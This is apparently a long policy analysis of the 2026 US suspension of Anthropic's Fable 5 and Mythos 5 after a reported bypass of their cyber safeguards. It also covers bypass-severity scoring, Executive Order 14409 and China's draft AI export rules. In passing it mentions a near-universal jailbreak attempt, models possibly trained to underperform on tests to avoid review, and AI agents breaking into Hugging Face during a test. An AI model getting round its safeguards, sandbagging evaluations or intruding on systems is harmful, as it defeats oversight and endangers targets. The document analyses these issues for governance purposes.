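These accounts are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It believed the order rested on a report it had since reviewed, and called the matter a misunderstanding. Both sides may have been accurate about different parts of a confused day. Officials may have thought Amazon's warning justified immediate action, while Anthropic wanted evidence that the bypass was dangerous.

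The order may have had a second reason. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* links it to worries about Chinese users, who might copy the model by distillation. This would explain two features of the order that Amazon's finding does not. The order divided users by nationality, although an American criminal could use the same bypass. It also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given to its partners without the cyber safeguards, so a way around those safeguards in Fable 5 revealed nothing new about Mythos 5.

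Commerce explained only in general terms why it eased the controls. The June 26 letter said officials had evaluated "diversion risks", the risk that a product reaches someone who should not have it, and found appropriate safeguards in place. Axios noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns. When the department lifted the remaining controls, The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributed the decision to a set of security commitments.

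Anthropic's published commitments include giving designated officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and telling the government quickly about significant bypasses. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. By the retry formula, if exactly 1% of attempts succeeded and each was independent, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. But a provider that hosts the model can notice an account that keeps trying and close it. Anthropic also says what gets through may be too vague to help an attacker.

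### Whether hosted access is an export

The government had plenty of practical power over Anthropic, but its legal authority was less certain. In Farrell and Newman's theory, a state can use a chokepoint only if it has both jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to exploit it. Commerce tried to meet the second requirement by applying export control law, which was written mainly for goods, software and technical information. Graylin and Rosenwasser, in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), say this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train one.

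Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Export Administration Regulations let Commerce confidentially notify a single company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The regulations also treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). Commerce therefore had the difficult task of arguing that Fable 5 releases technology to a user when it answers their question.

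The essay argues that this is a considerable stretch, because users of a hosted model never see its parameters, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department's export bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The argument is much stronger for Anthropic employees who work directly with the model's parameters, because the parameters are the technology.

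Commerce could reply that distillation lets a user extract some of the model's capability through its answers. The essay counters with an analogy to ordinary software. Skilled people can sometimes, with a lot of work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the regulations still exclude that version from the deemed export rule. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing that version a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make hosted access one.

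The essay also considers law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop something the regulations already cover. This theory would fit a decomposed capability better, because a regulator could distinguish an answer that supplies a missing step from one that anyone could get elsewhere. But Commerce's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

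The letter's legal basis also did not match its reach. Commerce cited a section on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from all countries. Commerce did not specify in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

Some lawyers took the government's side. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless presents the argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a powerful AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they are meant to govern. On this reading, the prudent course was to stop the transfer before settling the technical argument.

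Others wanted an explanation. A letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), called the order an apparently significant new application of export law. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A regulator who wanted to repeat the order would therefore still face the question of whether hosted access is an export.

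### The substitution test

Anthropic's main technical defence was that Amazon's researchers had obtained nothing from Fable 5 that they could not have got from a weaker model. To check, it ran a test of marginal uplift, giving other models the tasks in Amazon's report.

For identifying the flaws, Anthropic says that many less capable models could match Fable 5, and names Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. For the single exploit demonstration, it says that every model it tried succeeded. There were eight:

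- Claude Haiku 4.5
- Claude Sonnet 4.6
- Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8
- GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Kimi K2.7

The first claim is weaker than the second because Anthropic does not say whether all eight models found the flaws or only some did. It also doesn't report how many attempts each model had, how many false alarms they raised, or whether they received the same code and instructions as Fable 5. Fort's tests of small models on isolated functions showed how much such details matter.

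If Opus 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 could both reproduce Amazon's exploit demonstration, it was probably far easier than the work that makes the top tier dangerous. Opus 4.6 had almost always failed when Anthropic had it build exploits for Firefox.

A task that every model passes can't separate a weak model from a strong one, so the test also can't show what the bypass might have achieved on something harder. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the security expert Katie Moussouris, who says Amazon's researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Success on these targets shows that Fable 5 did work it should have refused. To learn whether the bypass unlocked the model's full ability, someone would have to try it on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find or exploit, and compare the results with those of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

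Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models. It may have compared them with other models to establish this, but its published results cover only the flaws in Amazon's report.

Anthropic was also an interested party. It had a product off the market, had recently filed for a stock market listing, and was trying to persuade the government that the bypass was minor. The best outside evidence comes from Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has held government advisory roles. Anthropic gave her Amazon's report and asked for her opinion. Fortune reported on June 15 that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison, that Anthropic was not paying her and that the report showed "the model working as intended" for defence.

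Her opinion supports Anthropic's description of the bypass as minor, but she was judging the report, and nobody outside the company appears to have published a repeat of the test on the other models. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the American government's AI testing institute, examined its old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. That assessment doesn't show what the other models could do.

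Seven of the eight substitutes in Anthropic's test were hosted models from American companies, and the government could have restricted those too. Only Kimi K2.7 came from a company outside the United States. So even if the test is entirely right, only one model in it supports the claim that no American order could have withdrawn the demonstrated capability, though the other evidence on cheap and open-weight models makes that claim easy to believe.

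Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout the suspension, and according to Anthropic, the public could still get the same demonstration from at least five of them. The order did not try to prevent this. The suspension withheld only any Fable 5 capabilities that nobody had yet shown a bypass could unlock.

### Doubt about the barrier

Officials rejected Anthropic's argument about other models. Fortune reported on June 18 that they still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. If they meant the particular flaws in Amazon's report, the substitution test is a good answer. But a better argument for the order does not depend on those flaws.

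Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards separated the public from a system that Anthropic says can find and exploit flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Anthropic had assured officials that the safeguards were strong, but two days after the release, Amazon reported that its researchers had bypassed them. The bypass mattered more than what the researchers obtained with it, because the next person might obtain something much worse. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* describes officials developing new doubts about the safeguards for roughly this reason.

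The argument is stronger because one mistake would be easier to reverse than the other. If the government suspended the model unnecessarily, it could restore access in a few weeks, but if it waited and an attacker used the model to build exploits for widely used software, nobody could take them back.

How much a small bypass should increase the worry depends on how common small bypasses are when a barrier is otherwise sound. Suppose that officials began with a 10% suspicion that the safeguards had a serious hole, and that a barrier with a serious hole would show a small bypass within days 90% of the time. Let q be the chance that a barrier without one would do the same. After a small bypass appears, the probability of a serious hole is

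0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × q).

The suspicion rises only from 10% to 14% if small bypasses are common even in good barriers (q = 60%), but it rises to 67% if they are rare (q = 5%). These numbers are invented, but the disagreement between Anthropic and the government was largely about q.

In effect, Anthropic replied that q is high. It believes no developer can make a model fully resistant to bypasses, and every safeguard in the industry has narrow ones. It therefore designed Fable 5 so that a narrow bypass would usually reach only the safety margin, while a universal one would be hard to find and monitoring would help to detect its use. It regards Amazon's technique as a borderline case of a narrow bypass, which unlocked routine defensive work that the classifiers blocked out of caution. Other people had also reported bypasses that Anthropic considered harmless or minor. These reports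 suggest that small failures were common, although the assessment of their severity is Anthropic's own.

The AISI result seems a better reason for concern than Amazon's report. In only a brief test, AISI made progress towards a universal bypass, which bears directly on whether the whole barrier could fail. Anthropic disclosed this result at launch, two days before Amazon's warning, so the government could already have taken it into account.

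Anthropic also objected to the order's implied standard, arguing that if one narrow bypass is enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one. That is a serious objection to a general rule, but it doesn't show that Fable 5 was safe. A regulator could reserve the strict standard for models whose abilities without safeguards go far beyond those of available substitutes. The regulator would still need to explain what evidence would satisfy it, since by Anthropic's argument testing can't prove that no bypasses remain. According to Fortune, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the restrictions would end once the government's security concerns had been addressed, but the published parts of Lutnick's letters contain no test for deciding when that condition is met.

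### Scoring a bypass by what it adds

Anthropic proposed such a test. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of bypasses, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
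- Breadth is the number of different targets or offensive tasks for which it works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

Capability gain matters most in scoring a bypass. If there is none, scoring stops and the bypass is rated informational, however broad, easy or well known it is. Gain is measured against security tools as well as other AI models. False alarms lower the score, because if an attacker needs an expert to pick out the useful answers, the model hasn't replaced the expert's judgement.

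Anthropic illustrates the criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find Log4Shell at that time would score highly, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it then. The same bypass would score zero today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

If the substitution test is right, the capability gain in Amazon's report was zero and the bypass was informational. The scale gives the right score for the answers the researchers obtained, but officials were worried about answers nobody had obtained yet, and this is the scale's main weakness. The draft partly allows for this by letting reviewers raise a score if the bypass exploits a flaw that will take a long time to fix, or if it becomes more dangerous when combined with other bypasses. Reviewers would have to judge whether to do so before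 anyone had demonstrated serious harm.

The breadth criterion is useful when a capability is split into steps because, as Anthropic points out, a broad technique is more likely to cover every step an attack needs. But a narrow bypass can also be serious if it supplies the one step an attacker can't get elsewhere. A bypass that unlocked only exploit construction would be more useful to a well-equipped group than one that unlocked scanning, detection and triage, since the group already has other ways to do those.

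Comparing each model with the rest of the market has another problem. If two developers have equally capable models and someone finds a bypass for each, each developer can say that its own bypass adds nothing because the other model is available. Both bypasses then score zero, although closing both would remove the capability. A regulator would need to score them together, against what would remain if both developers closed theirs.

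The developer should not be the only scorer either, since a low score keeps its product on sale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the systems that security teams have used for two decades to rank software flaws. Those systems offer a precedent for a shared scale, though the capability gain from a bypass changes with each new model, while a software flaw stays the same.

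### The cost to users and defenders

Glasswing members lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and some lost it for longer because the June 26 letter covered only named organisations. Axios reports that the loss stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. TechCrunch's *Disarming the Defenders* describes an open letter in which 76 security experts, including Moussouris and Alex Stamos, urged Lutnick to reverse the order. They argued that it took the best models away from defenders without slowing their adversaries.

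The second half of that claim is too strong if a serious bypass was possible, since the suspension would have kept attackers from using it. The loss to defenders is also hard to measure. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. If this included Mythos Preview, members who still had access to it could fall back on a model nearly as strong. Ordinary users had gained access to Fable 5 only three days earlier and could return to Opus 4.8.

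Some disruption continued after the models came back, because Anthropic's new classifier interrupts harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The fix for one minor bypass therefore made the safety margin larger again, which slightly inconveniences anyone who writes software with Fable 5.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the greatest damage was to foreign customers' trust. They point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised access without borders. A Japanese developer promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe these releases as responses to the order. The sales pitch was a good one, but no company trains such a model overnight, so the order can have affected only the pitch and the timing.

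They also argue that the order locked most engineers at the leading American laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, because the order applied only to Anthropic's models and the legal definition of a foreign person excludes citizens and lawful permanent residents, who include many foreign-born engineers. Still, the order shut out some of the people who would normally repair the safeguards, until Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees on June 26.

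The loss of trust also weakens security. When a customer moves from a hosted American model to one it runs on its own computers, Anthropic can no longer see or block the customer's requests, and the next order from Commerce will not affect that customer.

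## Executive Order 14409: a cyber benchmark as the trigger for oversight

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. It created a gentler process for models like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the Commerce Department restricted ten days later. A classified test of cyber skills determines which models qualify, so what the government oversees depends largely on how the test is designed.

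### What the order sets up

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. The NSA, together with the Treasury, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and others, had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold. The NSA's director determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define further.

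A developer that takes part can ask officials whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early to secure critical infrastructure, much as Project Glasswing's members did. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

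The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, a critical legal analysis, points out that the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves. The government and a developer could agree never to release it more widely.

Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who wrote that the framework was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for small updates. A step-change test differs from a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 50 points and a developer's successive models score 45, 55 and 65, the last two are covered, although each is only a modest improvement on the one before. A step-change rule might cover none of the three, and a developer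 could reach any level without being covered by taking small enough steps. Neither rule measures marginal uplift, which would require comparing the model with the best substitute from any supplier.

### A framework that only the participants have seen

White House officials went over the finished framework with a group of companies on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the officials did not plan to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026) reported that they did not let attendees photograph it.

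Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed sources. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. It also reported that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment. Employees would have limited access to it, and detailed logs would record who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

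The framework excludes open models from review before release and explicitly does not restrict them afterward. The lack of restrictions after release matters little, because nobody can recall the copies by then. The exclusion from review matters more, because an open-weight model can only be withheld before release. The immediate loss is probably small, since the strongest open-weight models in the tests of summer 2026 were Chinese and their developers were unlikely to show them to the NSA. But American companies also publish open-weight models, including the GPT-OSS models that Fort tested.

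Some of the secrecy is easy to defend, since a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them and avoid review, and the questions might help attackers. But officials could publish the definition of a covered model, or the rules for choosing partners, without revealing any questions. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies outside the briefings may not volunteer because they know too little about the process.

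Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, and that the standards agency NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money and already have the secure facilities needed. But they also work for the agencies that run the test, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

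### Voluntary review or licensing

Critics on both sides of American politics say the process is voluntary in name only. In June 2026, *What Should Be Done*, a post from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called it a de facto involuntary licensing regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, sets out the argument in more detail.

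The argument starts from the June 12 directive, which showed every developer what the government could do to a company that refused a request. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. Reports on July 8 said the administration had approved a broad launch. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it showed officials its plans, held the model back and released it when they agreed.

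This is good evidence that the government can delay a release without a formal licence. It is weaker evidence about the framework, which officials did not finish until August, and it can't show whether OpenAI would have refused if Anthropic's models had stayed online. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its stronger objection is that without public rules or court review, officials could favour one company or one set of trusted partners for political reasons.

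A Just Security article suggests that companies might also volunteer because the leading developers would help write the rules and choose the partners, which could protect them from smaller competitors. The article calls this a "Chokepoint State", borrowing Farrell and Newman's term for control over a hub. Deciding who may use the best American models would give the government power over companies that want them, but it would let the government control cyberattacks only if attackers couldn't get what they needed from other suppliers.

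The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey from that autumn, describes several bipartisan bills that would require audits, incident reports or tests before release. None had become law. One is the FRONTIER Act, co-sponsored by Rep. Lori Trahan, who told Nolan (2026) that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency". After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without her Republican co-author.

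### The same model on both sides of the line

Even with publication, any threshold based on a benchmark has the problem that a model's score depends on its scaffold, tools and budget. When Semgrep ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three scaffolds, the share of flaws it found varied 6.5-fold. If the NSA had set a threshold between the highest and lowest of those results, whether the model was covered would have depended on the scaffold.

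The budget alone can have this effect. Suppose that a test counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and that the threshold is 50% of tasks. Model A succeeds in 10% of attempts at each task and model B in 5%. The retry formula gives these scores:

| Attempts per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% |

Neither model is covered with five attempts, only model A is covered with ten, and both are covered with 20. Real scores would probably rise more slowly because some tasks are much harder than others, but testers would still have to decide when to stop.

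It also matters whether testers limit attempts or money. At the prices AISI paid in its network tests, the same budget would buy about 71 attempts by DeepSeek V4-Pro for each attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker on a budget would also compare models at equal spending.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such improvements non-model gains, meaning capability gains that don't come from a model's initial training or the standard training that follows. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, which develops the kind of model these rules would cover. They distinguish three sources of these gains.

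- Inference gain comes from using more computing power when the model runs, for example by letting it reason for longer or make more attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
- Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools and training for a narrow purpose. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first AI agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown flaw in real software.
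- Asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer and testers did not have, such as secret data or specialised hardware.

Inference gain is the easiest to forecast, because researchers have found that performance varies with computing power in a regular way. Systems gain is harder to predict, because a developer can't try every scaffold people might build later. Goemans and colleagues add that a scaffold spreads freely once its design is known, as ARTEX did.

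Asset gain is the best argument for having an intelligence agency run the test. The NSA may know of undisclosed flaws and have specialised test networks that a developer lacks, so it could learn what a rival state might do with the model. But criminals have assets too, and the stolen directory that Vapor Panda's operator gave to its agents seems to be one that no benchmark could have included.

### Asking what a particular attacker could do

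Goemans and colleagues propose that testers ask what an actor with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, instead of searching for the model's absolute limit. They say developers are increasingly doing this already. The NSA might ask, for example, whether five people with $50,000 and publicly available tools could use a model to take over a company's network within a month. The number of attempts would then follow from the assumed money and time, instead of being a technical choice buried in the test.

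Someone would still have to choose which attacker the test assumes. A test that assumes a well-funded state would put many more models over the threshold than one that assumes a lone criminal. But the criminal may gain more from the model, because a state already employs specialists who can build exploits. To measure that gain, testers would have to compare what the attacker could do with the new model and with the best substitutes. Goemans and colleagues propose assessing the attacker with the new model, but they don't propose the comparison.

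The answer can also go out of date, because a scaffold published six months after the test might let the same five people do much more. Goemans and colleagues accept that even this kind of test may miss what outsiders eventually achieve, and they recommend that developers keep testing models after release as new techniques appear. The order provides for government access before release but does not mention retesting afterwards.

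One objection they discuss is that the model still determines the outcome, since a scaffold can improve a weak model only so far. Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They reply that the best scaffolds may still need the best models, but as cheap models and scaffolds improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability even if the maximum doesn't change. They want other measures to supplement rules on models, not replace them.

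The objection is strong for exploit construction, where Kimi K3 produced no full exploits on ExploitBench and a scaffold that gave it more attempts might not have helped. Goemans and colleagues also grant that complex scaffolds can bring increasing returns with better models, so withholding the best model may withhold the largest gains from scaffolding. The reply is more persuasive for steps that cheap models can already perform, such as detecting plain flaws. It also matters more to a small hospital, which has to worry about how many capable attackers there are, than to a ministry, which perhaps only the best attackers would target.

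### The model, the system or the company

If a score depends on so much besides the model, a regulator could attach duties to something other than the model. Goemans and colleagues examine duties on the provider of a system (a model with its scaffold and tools) and on the company that develops or deploys a model or system. They also consider monitoring by cloud providers.

| What the duty attaches to | Possible trigger | What it can reach | What it misses |
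|---|---|---|---|
| Model | benchmark score | a hosted model with a clear lead at some step | gains that appear after the test |
| System | score with scaffold and tools | a commercial hacking agent far more capable than the model inside it | private scaffolds and free copies |
| Company | revenue or research spending | all the company's models, including ones it uses only internally | small developers and people running open-weight models |

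Placing duties on systems would bring the test closer to what attackers use. Goemans and colleagues would limit these duties to the minority of systems that substantially increase a model's capabilities, since a language-learning app needs no inspection for cyber risk. They suggest that providers test these systems and add safeguards, as model developers do now. These providers would be hard to find among the many companies that build on AI models. A regulator could reach a company that sells automated penetration testing, because it has customers and a business to protect, but GTG-1002's operators built their own scaffold and had no reason to register it.

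*Entity-based regulation in frontier AI governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ball and Ramakrishnan, makes the case for regulating companies. Goemans and colleagues describe this approach as moving attention from individual models to the organisations behind them, because a company's structure, incentives and internal decisions affect how it handles risk. A regulator might require committees, reporting channels or authorisation to operate. The company would then have to examine any capability gain that came from something other than the model itself, for instance by reviewing a model again before allowing it to reason for longer, or testing a new scaffold for misuse before release.

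Legal duties on companies can also cover harm before a model's release. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The White House framework still had no process for publicly reporting such incidents, according to Axios. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, whether or not a model passes a cyber threshold.

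The trigger can also be much simpler. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework that covers only developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. An accountant can check those figures without choosing a scaffold. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only by asking a federal judge, and only if the model poses a near-term risk of harm at least roughly as severe as mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that rule because it had lost two products to an order with no such limits.

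The approach is weak because size is only a rough guide to danger. Goemans and colleagues warn that the approach does poorly with open-weight models, scattered developers and cases where nobody is clearly responsible. A cyberattack pipeline can have all three problems. An attacker might download a model from one company, take a scaffold from a volunteer programmer and run both on a rented server. Anthropic's spending test would leave out the volunteer, and a duty on the model's developer would not stop someone from using a copy. Requirements on companies can also turn into box-ticking, or favour large firms that can afford the paperwork.

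By the end of the year, the administration was moving towards voluntary company commitments. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by a Russian state outlet quoting a White House statement of early December, says six American companies (Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia) had agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They also promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December. The group includes none of the Chinese developers whose open-weight models AISI tested.

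### Repairing flaws instead of restricting models

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which doesn't depend on identifying dangerous models. In the pipeline arithmetic, patching a flaw reduces the chance of success to zero for any attack that needs it, whether the attacker used Mythos 5, a downloaded model or a human expert, but only on machines where someone has installed the patch.

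The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14. Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* describes it as a voluntary programme run by the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War, separate from the framework for models. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* reports that CISA launched software in August to check reports of flaws found with AI and remove duplicates. Qualifying reports then go to VINCE, the platform CISA already used to tell software makers about flaws.

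This work addresses a bottleneck, because repairs are slower than discovery. Suppose that models find 100 real flaws a week in a group of projects and maintainers can fix 40. After ten weeks, 600 flaws remain. If a better model doubles the rate of discovery, 1,600 remain. If discovery stays at 100 a week but help lets maintainers fix 80, 200 remain.

Gold Eagle can improve these numbers without finding any more flaws. Removing duplicates saves maintainers from checking the same report repeatedly, and ranking the rest can help them spend their 40 weekly fixes on the most serious flaws. However, Gold Eagle only coordinates repairs and does not direct companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism,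 major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Partial patching is more effective against attacks that chain many flaws together than against attackers who have many chains to choose from. Suppose defenders have fixed 20% of the flaws an attacker can find, and an attack needs three of them. The chance that all three remain, so that the attack still works, is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. But an attacker with five such chains that share no flaws has a 97% chance that at least one still works. If defenders fix 60% of the flaws, that attacker's chance falls to 28%. These figures assume that fixes are spread evenly among the flaws, whereas defenders who triage well would concentrate on the ones attackers are most likely to use.

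Installing patches adds further delay. If 5% of the remaining vulnerable machines install a patch each day, 95% are still exposed after one day and 21% after 30. A model like Mythos Preview needs only hours to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, so an attacker with one could strike before most users had installed the patch. Faster disclosure without faster installation could therefore leave the slowest users worse off.

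A clearinghouse also has to hold information about unfixed flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that concentrating sensitive data in federal systems could attract attackers, and reports that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. When Gold Eagle launched, the main legal protections for companies that share such information were set to expire on September 30, 2026.

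Some defenders need more than a list of flaws, and the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools and, where appropriate, covered frontier models. These organisations may have few people to test and install updates, so this help could be as useful to them as earlier warnings. But patching would not have protected the Greek government body that Vapor Panda attacked with keys from an old directory, because its administrators needed to replace the keys.

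## China's draft export rules and the supply of open-weight models

The White House framework leaves out open-weight models, and the strongest ones in the summer 2026 tests were Chinese. So how long an American restriction keeps a capability from attackers depends partly on what developers in China publish. On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export rules that could slow the supply of these models.

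The proposal would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, explains that additions in recent years mostly covered ways of processing rare earths, magnets and battery materials, where China's dominance gives it leverage. AI models fit that pattern less well because China leads only in open-weight models.

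### Several parts of the pipeline on one list

The June order from the US Commerce Department restricted two named models. The Chinese draft covers models, agents and attack tools separately. It bans some exports and requires a licence for others. The table uses the summary in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Akin, and matches each entry to the nearest part of a cyberattack pipeline.

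| Part of the pipeline | Technology in the draft | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | weights (trained parameters), source code and architecture of the largest or highest-ranked models | licence |
| Scaffold | agent technology for planning, using tools and coordinating several agents | licence |
| Scaffold and model together | high-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | ban |
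| Scanning and detection | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | licence |
| Exploit construction | AI that generates malicious code and changes it to avoid detection, if it can attack those same systems | ban |

Most of these entries apply only above a technical benchmark. Like Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5, the draft is stricter about attack code than about finding flaws.

The categories are hard to keep apart because one general-purpose model may be able to do everything in the table. A developer exporting such a model would have to work out whether it is a large model, a tool for discovering flaws, a generator of malicious code, or all three. The classification matters because licences are available only for the first two.

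The rules would also apply only to technology that leaves China, so they would not stop a group inside the country from using a Chinese model against foreign targets, as Vapor Panda may have done.

### Three thresholds for large models

A large model would need a licence if it took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

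ChinaTalk compared the first two thresholds with Epoch AI's estimates. As of October 20, no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. Four models exceeded two trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models.

These results differ because many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each token. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at

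6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The name of one of the two Qwen models, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. By the rule of thumb, a model with those parameter counts would have to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, compared with about 7 trillion if all its parameters were active. A threshold based only on training operations would therefore miss some very large models.

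But developers choose how many parameters a model has, and ChinaTalk warns that they could keep a model just under two trillion. Doing so may not reduce performance much. In late November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report reprinted in The Business Times. If that is true, developers can reach the level of performance the threshold was meant to cover with less than half the parameters.

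The top-ten condition is the vaguest. The draft refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms but doesn't name any. ChinaTalk notes that the rankings could measure overall performance, specialised abilities, usage, training efficiency or safety. If they measure safety, a model could fall under the rule because it ranks highly for safety.

A ranking is better than a fixed number in one respect, because it changes as other developers improve, as marginal uplift does. But withholding the tenth-best model in the world may achieve very little, since there are nine better substitutes, and a model outside the top ten on every published list could still be the best free option for one step in a pipeline.

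### Hosted access and open release

China's Commerce Ministry says customers abroad could keep using a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface. Akin adds that the developer would need a licence to install the same model on computers outside China. This approach is nearly the reverse of the American order of June 12, which treated foreign access to a hosted model as the export. It avoids the legal difficulty that the *Harvard Law Review* essay raised, because users of a hosted model never receive its parameters.

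It is also a reasonable line for security if the company hosting the model looks for misuse and closes the accounts responsible, though the exemption doesn't require the company to do either.

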